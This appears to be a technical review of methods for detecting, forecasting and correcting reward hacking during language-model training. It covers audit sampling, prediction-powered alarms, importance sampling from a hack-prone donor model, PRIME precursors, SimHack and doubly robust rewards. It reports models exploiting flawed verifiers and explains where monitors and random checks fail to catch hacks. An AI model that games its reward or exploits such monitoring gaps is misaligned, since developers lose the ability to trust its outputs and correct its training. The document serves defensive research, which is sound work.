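The judge's verdicts can define the groups. Before training degraded it, the judge in the example flagged 5% of programs, and 81% of those were hacks. Only 1% of the unflagged programs were hacks. If the developers sample each group in proportion to its size, the variance is 36% of what plain random checks give, the same as with the weighted formula. Neyman allocation assigns 17 of every 100 checks to the flagged group instead of 5, which lowers the variance to 27%. Most checks still go to unflagged programs because they are so numerous that even a 1% hack rate matters.

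*Active sampling* goes further and gives each output its own checking probability, π. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

(1/N) Σ [f + (y − f) × ξ/π],

where N is the number of outputs and ξ is 1 if the system checks an output and 0 if it doesn't. An error found on an output with a 1 in 20 chance of a check counts 20 times. The average of ξ/π is 1 for every output, so the estimate remains unbiased. Its variance is

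(1/N) × {Var(y) + E[(y − f)²(1/π − 1)]}.

For a fixed budget, the best π is proportional to the judge's root mean square error on outputs of that kind. Nobody knows this error exactly, so Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past cases to predict its size, or use the judge's stated confidence when the verdict is yes or no. They tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, and in one experiment it needed over 80% fewer labels than classical sampling.

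The system has to record the actual probability that each program was checked. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows that any mismatch between the recorded and actual probabilities creates a bias proportional to the judge's error. Suppose the judge flags 5% of programs, the true hack rate is 20%, and a full queue drops a fifth of the checks at random without recording it. The correction then averages 12 points instead of 15, and the estimate averages 17% instead of 20%.

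Using confidence to choose which items to check is also risky. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that inaccurate uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse than uniform sampling. They avoid this by moving the sampling probabilities towards uniform when the scores are poor. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing checks, using 10,000 synthetic items and three simulated judges. Concentrating checks where the judges disagreed was markedly worse than checking uniformly, and concentrating them where the average judge score was inconclusive was no better. A rule that used past checks to estimate how much human labels varied among similar items saved 10.4% of the labels.

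The same researchers also tested their complete method with real language-model judges. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

### Why every output needs some chance of a check

The developers need to check some of the programs the judge doesn't flag. If they check only the 5% it flags, their data will be the same whether 1% or 50% of the others are hacks. With 81% of the flagged programs confirmed as hacks, the overall hack rate could be anything from 4% to 99%, and checking more flagged programs narrows this range only slightly. The formula for active sampling also fails, because it divides by each program's probability of being checked, which is zero for the unflagged ones. Leaving those programs out of the correction means trusting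 the judge about them completely.

If a share w of outputs can never be selected for checking, up to w of all outputs could be undetected hacks. A policy trained against the judge will tend to produce outputs that the judge confidently accepts, which are the ones a confidence-based rule would stop checking.

Giving confidently accepted programs a tiny chance of being checked removes the bias but makes the estimate erratic. If a program with a 0.1% chance of a check is checked and turns out to be a hack, it counts as 1,000 hacks. Among 10,000 programs, that one discovery raises the estimated hack rate by 10 percentage points. With a minimum probability of 2.5%, it would add 0.4 points.

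Zrnic and Candès give every output a minimum chance of being checked by mixing the active rule with uniform sampling. Their default for data that arrive one at a time is an equal mix, so at an average sampling rate of 5%, every output has at least a 2.5% chance of being checked. Gao, Hu and colleagues instead set a fixed minimum and apply Neyman allocation above it.

The floor also limits how soon checks can find a new kind of hack that the judge misses. In the running example, about 243 of the 256 programs in each step are unflagged, so a 1% floor means checking about 2.4 of them per step. If 5% of these programs become hacks, finding the first one takes about eight steps on average. With a 0.1% floor, it takes about 82 steps.

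### Prediction-powered alarms

An estimate made at one moment doesn't control false alarms over a whole run. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to the bets behind a sequential test. If e(y) is the payoff for verdict y, they replace it with

e(f) + [e(y) − e(f)] × ξ/π.

Every output now changes the balance, whether or not it is checked. The average payoff is the same as if the system had checked everything, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate. The judge and the checking probabilities may change during the run, as long as they depend only on earlier data and the features of the current output.

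The payoff must never be negative, so the checking probability π must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values of e(y). The earlier bet, with a safe limit of 2%, returned 0.969 for a clean output and 2.5 for a hack, so it would need a checking probability of at least 61%. With a checking probability of 1%, a bet can return at most about 1.01 for a hack.

These small bets cancel much of the judge's benefit. When the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, with a 1% sampling rate and A = 1,000, adding the judge with a correlation of 0.8 in this way lengthens the delay from 166 steps to about 183, even with the best bet size. A perfect judge would shorten the delay to about 90 steps. Predictions help more when errors are common and the rise is small. For a rise from 20% to 25%, a perfect judge would make detection nearly seven times as fast.

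Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert tested the method on a classifier that identifies types of forest cover. They collected labels for about 0.5% of the data and simulated drift by corrupting a growing share of the labels. The prediction-powered test raised the alarm far sooner than a test that used only the checked labels. Trusting the predictions without correction gave a false alarm before the error rate passed the limit. None of the methods raised an alarm when there was no drift. In another test, the prediction-powered method accurately located a sudden change that the test with labels alone did not detect. The paper's other experiments estimated the prevalence of diabetes using 1% of the labels and recovered causal links in synthetic data using 10%.

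This method requires control over which outputs are checked. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. For each output, a predictor gives a set of possible verdicts that leaves out the right one at a known rate. The test uses the lowest payoff that any verdict in the set would give and subtracts a penalty for that error rate. On forest-cover data with only occasional labels, it again detected drift much sooner than a test using the labels alone.

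### Detection delays with language models

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for detection delays. At each time step, the monitor received one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones, so about 6% of the examples were labelled. It tracked the average error since the start and raised an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeded the limit.

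In the first test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and a larger classifier supplied the predictions. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Monitoring with both labels and predictions raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for labels alone, which shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160. A monitor with no labels after deployment never raised an alarm.

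The second test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. From step 200, the researchers mixed in questions the model couldn't answer, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. A stronger predictor helped more: with a weight that adapted to past data, the alarm came on average at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the predictions and at step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model did. With a fixed weight of 1, the alarm using the 3-billion-parameter model came at step 528, barely earlier than without predictions.

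False alarms stayed below the 15% target in the question-answering test, but that target is lenient, and the main experiments allowed up to 25%. Zhang and colleagues also found that using a poor predictor with a fixed weight could be slower than using labels alone. They attribute this to the predictions widening the range of possible values, which loosens the bound unless the variance falls enough to compensate. The same kind of restriction shrinks the bets in prediction-powered e-values.

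None of these tests trained a policy against the predictor. Their drift came from noise, corrupted labels or harder questions, which make a model's answers worse without teaching it to fool a judge. The source of the drift affects how many checks the predictions save, but not the guarantees against false alarms, provided that the policy can't predict which outputs will be checked. Zhang and colleagues set the weight from the 60 labels collected over the previous 60 steps. At a hack rate of 5%, 60 checks find about three hacks, too few to show whether the judge still catches most of them. A policy that learns to fool the judge within those 60 steps would leave the monitor using a weight that suited the old policy. The same correction can also repair the training reward, as in Wang's arithmetic experiment, where the policy does learn from the judge's scores.

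## Finding exploits while they are still rare

If one program in 10,000 is a hack, 13 random checks per training step take about 2,300 steps to reach a 95% chance of finding one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem with estimation. When an event's probability is far below 1/n, n ordinary samples almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Hacks can spread in far fewer than 2,300 steps, so researchers have looked for ways to predict them.

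### Sampling from a model that hacks more often

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a second model, the *proposal*, which produces hacks more often than the policy does. It then weights each hack to correct for the difference:

estimate = (1/n) Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if output x is a hack and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the output's probability under the policy, and Q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The proposal produces x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the weight, so the expected value is the sum of P(x) over all hacks. That sum is the policy's true hack rate. This holds as long as the proposal can produce every hack that the policy can.

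The method can work well for moderately rare events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made chat models less safe by adding a vector to their internal activations, then used the altered models as proposals. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

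A proposal that hacks often can still give a bad estimate if it rarely produces the kind of hack the policy usually writes. Suppose the policy hacks one program in 10,000. In a tenth of these hacks it first plans to cheat, and in the rest it writes a careless shortcut without planning to cheat. The proposal plans to cheat half the time but hardly ever writes the careless shortcut.

| Kind of hack | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
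|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.001% | 50% | 0.00002 |
| Careless | 0.009% | 0.01% | 0.9 |

A sample of 1,000 programs from the proposal contains about 500 planned hacks, and there is a 90% chance that it contains no careless ones. The estimate is then 0.001%, a tenth of the true value. If one careless hack appears, it outweighs all the planned hacks combined and raises the estimate to 0.091%, about nine times the true value. The average over many such samples is exactly right, but about 90% of the individual estimates are far too low.

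Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If p is the true hack rate and r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are hacks, the variance is

(p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how much the mix of hacks differs between the policy and the proposal. In the example, the first term in the brackets is about 1 and the second is about 8,100. Ordinary sampling would give 9,999, so this proposal saves less than a fifth of the samples. If the proposal wrote planned hacks 5% of the time and careless ones 45% of the time, every hack would have the same weight and the second term would vanish. A hundred programs would then give a standard error of a tenth of the true rate.

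*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in general, the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence from the proposal to the policy's own distribution of hacks. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition that, for nearly all the hacks the policy would write, n must greatly exceed the hack's weight divided by p. For a careless hack, that ratio is 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000.

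Developers can't rely on the sample to reveal a wrong estimate. In the 90% of samples without a careless hack, the estimate is wrong, yet all the weights are equal and the apparent standard error is only about 3% of the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small sample variance is an unreliable sign of accuracy. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also construct a case where this fails because half of the probability lies on one outcome that the sample almost never includes.

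Long outputs make the problem worse because a text's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If the policy makes each of 50 tokens 1.2 times as likely as the proposal does, the text's weight is 1.2^50, or about 9,100.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal to produce the event while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. They tested this on more than 300 rare events with known probabilities, using two small language models. For events defined by which tokens appear in the text, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. It needs no examples of the event, but it needs a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. If that score favours only some of the ways the event can happen, the others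 end up like the careless hacks.

### EleutherAI's donor model

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for early signs of hacking. Its dataset had about 1,200 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem came with a verifier vulnerable to one exploit, a secure verifier, and a hint that explained the flaw well enough to exploit it. One flawed verifier skipped every test if the program contained a certain phrase, and another ran only the test cases that the program supplied.

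The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to hack by fine-tuning it on examples of 14 exploit types. They then measured hacking on other exploit types at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They did not use reinforcement learning to teach the hacking, partly because it gave less predictable results. An earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, describes how hard it was to get models to hack through reinforcement learning.

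To get a proposal, they trained another copy, the *donor model*, on the exploit types used for testing. Its training examples gave the exploit right after the problem, with no reasoning. When allowed to reason, the donor still hacked about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention. The researchers gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, which continued from there. The weight is therefore the probability of only those opening words under the model under study, divided by their probability under the donor.

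The donor's short openings were more probable under the model than the alternatives and led to hacks more often. At the first checkpoint, its five-word openings had an average log probability of −15.8 and led to a hack 4.1% of the time. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to hacks almost as often, but their log probability averaged −44.5. Openings written by Claude averaged −28.8 and led to hacks only 0.5% of the time. Using 100 words from the donor raised the hack rate to 18.6% but lowered the average log probability to −145.9.

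For comparison, the researchers measured the true hack rate by sampling each problem without any opening, 64 times at the earlier checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

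Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also erratic, because each depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate rose. (The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a rate, but the formula allows it.) By the time the estimates were roughly right, ordinary sampling could easily find the hacks. A developer therefore can't use a tiny estimate as evidence that a training run is safe.

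EleutherAI found the likely cause by searching the reasoning behind ordinary hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early hacks looked accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in code that exploited the verifier. The donor's openings mentioned the exploit from the start, so they missed the most common route, much as the proposal in the example misses the careless shortcut.

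How steeply the estimates rose was more useful than their level. The researchers used the slope over the first two or three checkpoints to try to predict whether each exploit type would ever exceed a 10% hack rate. Six of the 16 cases did. The usual measure of such a prediction is the *AUC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen case that passed 10% has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. The slopes ranked 54 of the 60 possible pairs correctly at the first cutoff, an AUC of 0.90, and all 60 at the second, an AUC of 1.00. With Claude's openings, the AUC was only 0.52 at the second cutoff, about the same as guessing.

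EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other material, which differed from the exploit problems in style, format and content. The test therefore mostly checked whether the slopes could distinguish a model trained to hack from one that wasn't. Only the other two came from the model trained on exploits, too few to show that the method can predict which exploits will spread within one run. In real reinforcement learning, a model can also find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

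### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce bad behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour, and uses the largest values to predict how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much bigger set.

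The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

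The main tests used prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts. It came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. The share within one order of magnitude was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

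Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that without generating many answers. The forecast also relies on only ten data points, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the first set. Jones and colleagues assume the same model and the same kind of prompts throughout, which is a more basic limit for training. Their method could estimate how hackable the worst task in a large pool is for the current policy, but not what the policy will do after another hundred training steps.

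### Asking the model about known hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for changes in the policy that come before hacking. They call the precursor PRIME. It is the combined ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the proxy will accept it, and explain how a wrong program could pass.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete suite but failed the complete one. For each program, they asked the model one question about each of the three abilities, and two language-model judges rated the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of these programs for which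 all three answers scored at least 4.

The ability to judge correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict the proxy at step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before that.

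The score also helped predict later hacking when the current hack rate was low. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, those with a high score averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later, while those with a low score averaged 5%. Reading the model's ordinary reasoning would have revealed less, because it omitted about a third of the exploit explanations that the model gave when questioned directly.

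PRIME's warning came 40 steps before the hack rate reached 25%, but random checks can raise an alarm long before the rate gets that high. At a 5% sampling rate, they detect a jump in the hack rate from 2% to 10% in about six steps. It is therefore unclear how much warning PRIME would add to a good sampling scheme.

A high score means that the model can exploit the proxy, whether or not it goes on to do so. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete test suite at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3% of outputs, but the score stayed at about 0.73. As a forecast of hacking under the new reward, the score would have been a false alarm, but it did indicate that hacking would return if the loopholes did. When the researchers restored the old reward 80 steps later, hacking rose to 25% in 22 steps.

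They found similar signals in the model's internal activations a few steps earlier than in its answers. But they learned what to look for from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, so a developer could use those signals only in a later run.

### Simulating a training run in advance

SimHack, the simulator from Deng and colleagues, makes its prediction before training begins. It keeps three probabilities for each coding task: that the model's program will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step it draws outcomes for a batch of tasks and updates the probabilities by a rule of the form

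new state ∝ α × old state + β.

The factor α strengthens or weakens a task's existing tendencies, and the term β lets a hack on one task make hacks on others more likely. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, and the simulator learns them from real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times, which is useful because real runs with identical settings also differ.

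Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million outputs. They defined onset as the first step at which half of the outputs were hacks. In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each new combination. The simulator's ranking of the eight combinations correlated with the real ranking at 0.85. For one combination both errors were zero, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. Without that combination, the errors average 12.9% and 26.9%.

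The initial hack rate alone predicted the onset of hacking poorly. Hacking took over sooner when the model produced more programs per task and when easy tasks came first. The researchers suggest that correct programs are scarce once training reaches the hard tasks, so hacks face less competition. They used the simulator to choose four task orders, which delayed onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

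The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. In the main environment, the researchers also sampled 1,024 programs from the untrained model for each of 992 tasks. Each of these roughly one million programs needed a verdict.

### Whether the exploit must already be known

| Method | What developers need beforehand | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
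| EleutherAI's donor model | Examples of each exploit | Which exploit types will spread |
| Extrapolation by Jones and colleagues | Typical prompts and a test for the behaviour | The worst prompt in a larger set |
| PRIME | Known hacks with trusted verdicts | How much hacking will follow, and how soon |
| SimHack | A hack detector and earlier runs on the same tasks | The range of onset times |

Knowing the exploit also helps to detect it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate language model write examples of hacking and honest work, then used them to build a monitor from the activations of a model that did not yet hack. After the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged every hacked response in a set of 553, with 14 false alarms. The monitor in *Monitoring Emergent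 Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) can flag a hack before the model has finished writing it. Both monitors detect hacks but do not forecast them.

Of the four forecasting methods, only extrapolation works without a description of the exploit. A full test suite can show whether a program is a hack even if nobody knows how the hack works, so developers could use it to measure each task's hack rate. But measuring very small rates takes many samples per task. Importance sampling would reduce that number, but it requires a proposal distribution, and to build one developers need examples of the exploit or a score that guides sampling towards it.

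The evidence also comes mostly from blatant exploits. EleutherAI left two exploit types out of its main analysis because they often arose from poor code rather than deliberate cheating. In one of SimHack's two environments, a program counted as a hack only if it passed the visible examples and failed every other test. The flawed median program is right for every list of odd length, so it would not have counted as a hack, but a random check with the full test suite would catch it.

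## How much checking keeps training on course

By the time checks raise an alarm, the policy has already learned from some of its hacks. The training algorithm can also use the results of those checks to correct the reward. The number of checks this takes depends largely on how the algorithm uses each result.

### Correcting the reward without bias

Let Y be the true result for a program, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The system checks each program with probability b, and V is 1 for a checked program and 0 for any other. The obvious way to use a check is to put the true result in place of the proxy:

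reward = V × Y + (1 − V) × proxy.

This reward averages bY + (1 − b) × proxy over the random choice of checks. A hack has a proxy score of 1 and a true result of 0, so at b = 5% it gets an average reward of 0.95, almost as much as a correct program.

The *doubly robust* reward divides the correction by the chance of a check:

reward = proxy + V(Y − proxy)/b.

An unchecked hack still earns 1, but a checked one now earns 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the hack's true result. For any output, V averages b, so the average reward is proxy + (Y − proxy) = Y. This is the active sampling formula, applied to each reward instead of to an estimated hack rate. The name refers to the fact that the average is correct if either the checking probabilities are correct or the proxy is unbiased.

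Basic policy-gradient training multiplies each output's reward by the direction that makes the output more probable, so if the reward is right on average, the update is too. Wang proves this for checks drawn at random with a known probability. Many practical algorithms clip or rescale their updates, so the guarantee doesn't hold exactly for them.

The correction adds noise. For a single output, the variance of the reward is

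(1/b − 1)(Y − proxy)².

Correcting the proxy reward with random checks adds a variance of 19 for a hack when the share of programs checked, b, is 5%, and 3 when b is 25%. It adds none for a correct program that passes the short suite, because the proxy reward is already right. A simpler unbiased reward, known as *inverse-probability weighting*, does without the proxy. It equals VY/b, where V is 1 if the program is checked and Y is 1 if it is correct. At b = 5%, each correct program that is checked gets a reward of 20, and every other program gets zero. The noise in this reward comes from correct programs instead of hacks, so it is noisier than the corrected proxy whenever correct programs outnumber hacks.

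### Copying a classmate's answer

Wang compared these rewards in 39 training runs of a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to work out arithmetic expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt also included a classmate's answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy was a small classifier's estimate of whether the model's answer was correct, and the other half was a bonus for giving the classmate's answer. A program supplied the true result by checking the final number. Each setting had three runs of 25,600 answers each.

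| Reward | Checks during training | Final accuracy | Average accuracy over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0 | 0.318 | 0.406 |
| Simple replacement, 5% | 1,242 | 0.320 | 0.423 |
| Inverse-probability weighting, 5% | 1,288 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| Doubly robust, 5% | 1,263 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Doubly robust, more checks where the proxy errs, 5% | 1,305 | 0.982 | 0.942 |
| The same with a recalibrated proxy, 5% | 1,288 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
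| True result for every answer | 25,600 | 0.982 | 0.967 |

With the proxy alone, the model ended up copying the classmate in 99.7% of its answers. Simple replacement at 5% made no real difference, and at 20% the final accuracy was only 0.448. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong slowed the decline, but the model still finished with an accuracy of 0.798 and copied 42% of the time.

All four unbiased rewards came close to the accuracy of full checking with about a twentieth of the checks. They differed more in how fast the model learned than in accuracy. The methods in the fifth and sixth rows use a form of Neyman allocation. The sixth also adjusts the proxy to fit earlier checks, which leaves smaller errors to correct.

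The 5% excludes 4,096 answers that Wang checked before training to build the classifier. Including them, the recalibrated version used 5,384 checks, or 21% of the answers in a run. Inverse-probability weighting didn't need the classifier, so it used only 1,288 checks in total. The proxy was unnecessary for final accuracy in this task, but it did help the model learn faster. At a 20% rate, inverse-probability weighting used 5,060 checks, nearly as many as the recalibrated version, and averaged 0.936 over the run, compared with 0.949 for the recalibrated version. Developers who can use one classifier for many runs would also need fewer checks per run, since they would label its training answers only once.

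Developers can also use checks to choose which saved copy of the model to keep. Wang had nine copies from each run. Choosing the one with the highest proxy score lost 12.9 percentage points of accuracy on average compared with the best copy. Spreading 64 checks evenly across the copies and combining the results with the proxy scores by the same formula reduced the loss to 2.8 points. Concentrating the checks on the leading copies did slightly worse.

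### Moving probability from hacks to correct outputs

When hacks become less probable, the policy may produce more rejected outputs rather than more correct ones. Moya and colleagues designed a method called *projected audit correction* to prevent this. It uses the checked hacks to estimate the direction in parameter space that raises the hack probability fastest, weighting each hack by the inverse of its probability of being checked. It then removes the part of this direction that would change how often the proxy accepts an output, and moves the parameters opposite to what remains. Every accepted output is either a hack or correct, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability the hacks lose goes to correct outputs.

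The simplest case again has one prompt, three possible outputs and a separate parameter for each. Suppose the policy gives the correct program a probability of 30%, the hack 30% and a rejected program 40%.

| Output | Push from the proxy | Push that lowers hacks fastest | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Hack | +0.12 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Rejected program | −0.24 | +0.12 | 0 |

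The unprojected push would raise the rejected program's parameter more than the correct program's. The projected push only moves probability from the hack to the correct program, but it must be strong enough to outweigh the proxy. In this example, the proxy raises the hack's probability at a rate of 0.043, and the correction lowers it at a rate of 0.045 times λ, a strength the developers choose, so the hack becomes less common only if λ is above 0.96.

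In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With this correction, 97.2% were correct when the system checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% were correct when it checked each accepted answer with a probability of one quarter. By the end, the verifier accepted nearly all answers, so the system was then checking close to a quarter of all answers in the second case.

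The method can be unstable in larger models. When Li and colleagues applied the original version to a model with 3 billion parameters, all of them trainable, the policy collapsed within one step, and they had to change how the method computes the projection. Moya and colleagues warn that when checks are sparse, the large weights make the estimated direction noisy, so a single correction may not oppose hacking at all.

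### The rate at which hacking stops paying

Many developers would prefer a plain penalty to a reweighted reward. With a plain penalty, random checks deter hacking only if they are frequent enough to make a hack worth less than an honest attempt.

Suppose a program that passes the quick tests earns A, one that fails them earns F, and a hack that a check exposes earns C. A hack earns A with probability 1 − b and C with probability b. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns sA + (1 − s)F on average. Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate

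b* = (1 − s)(A − F)/(A − C).

In the LeetCode environment that Li and colleagues used, the reward is 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for a well-formed failure and −2.5 for a caught hack. If b is the probability that a hack is caught and s is the probability that an honest attempt passes, the expected reward is 3.5 − 6b for a hack and 0.5 + 3s for an honest attempt. If we assume the model solves 35% of tasks, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 1.55, and a hack has the same expected reward when 32.5% of hacks are caught.

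| Solve rate | Caught hack earns 0.5 | Caught hack earns −2.5 | Caught hack earns −11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 35% | 65% | 32.5% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 4% |

Hacking is most attractive on tasks the model rarely solves, and an average solve rate obscures them. Checking 40% of passing programs would make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt on a typical task, but on a task the model almost never solves, it would almost always fail without hacking, so hacking would still earn more reward. This fits the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which hacking took hold only in runs on hard problems. If the model gets better at the task, the break-even rate falls, so a fixed checking rate is most likely to be too low early in training.

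The same calculation explains why simple replacement failed in the arithmetic task. A policy that always copies the classmate had an average proxy score of 0.959 and an accuracy of 0.318. A policy that gets every answer right would match the classmate 30% of the time, so its proxy score could be at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. With 5% replacement, the average reward is about 0.93 for copying and at most 0.67 for perfect accuracy. With 20% replacement, it is about 0.83 for copying and at most 0.72 for perfect accuracy. Copying gets the higher reward until the system checks at least about 31% of answers. The doubly robust reward has no such threshold, because a hack's average reward equals its true result at any checking rate above zero.

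Game theorists study the general problem as an *inspection game* and apply it to problems such as arms control and tax audits. An inspector with limited resources randomly inspects someone who would gain from breaking a rule unnoticed. In the usual equilibrium, inspections are just frequent enough that the other party expects to gain nothing by breaking the rule, and violations are just frequent enough to justify the inspections. An inspector who can commit in advance to a slightly higher rate completely deters a calculating opponent.

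A policy in training doesn't calculate its best strategy as an opponent would, but changes through many small updates, each based on the rewards its own outputs happened to receive. It can't switch to honest solutions on a task where it never produces a correct program. The details of the training algorithm can therefore shift the break-even rate a lot.

### Which checks change the policy most

In GRPO, a hack gains most when few other programs for its task pass. With 16 programs per task, k of which pass, and with the usual division by the spread of rewards, each passing program receives a push of

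√(15(16 − k)/(16k)).

This is 3.75 if only one program passes, 1.68 if four pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass.

In a task with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack gets a push of +1.68 and each failure −0.56 if nothing is checked. If the system checks all four hacks and gives them 0.5, the reward for a failure, all 16 rewards are equal, so every push is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Li and colleagues instead use a *reflected penalty*, which puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. A pass earns 3.5, so a caught hack gets 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. This reverses the pushes to −1.68 for each hack and +0.56 for each failure.

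If the system checks such a group only a third of the time, the average push on each hack is (2/3 − 1/3) × 1.68 = +0.56, so hacking still grows. The break-even rate for this group is one half, and a bigger penalty doesn't lower it, because dividing by the spread cancels the penalty's size when the system catches every hack in the group. Li and colleagues saw this in practice. Hacking persisted in both runs they tried with a penalty of −11.5 and whole-group checks covering 40% of passing programs, although the simple calculation gives a break-even rate of 13% for a solve rate of 35%.

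Li and colleagues sort the tasks by number of passes and check each task's passing programs as a group, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Suppose 120 of the 256 programs in a step pass, and the 16 tasks have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 passes. A budget of one third allows 40 checks. The system uses 36 to check the groups with one to eight passes, then checks the nine-pass group with probability 4/9. A budget of 0.1 allows 12 checks, and the system gets only as far as the five-pass group. Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves hacks with the smallest total push of any rule that checks whole groups, uses a fixed penalty and considers only the number of passes. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few.

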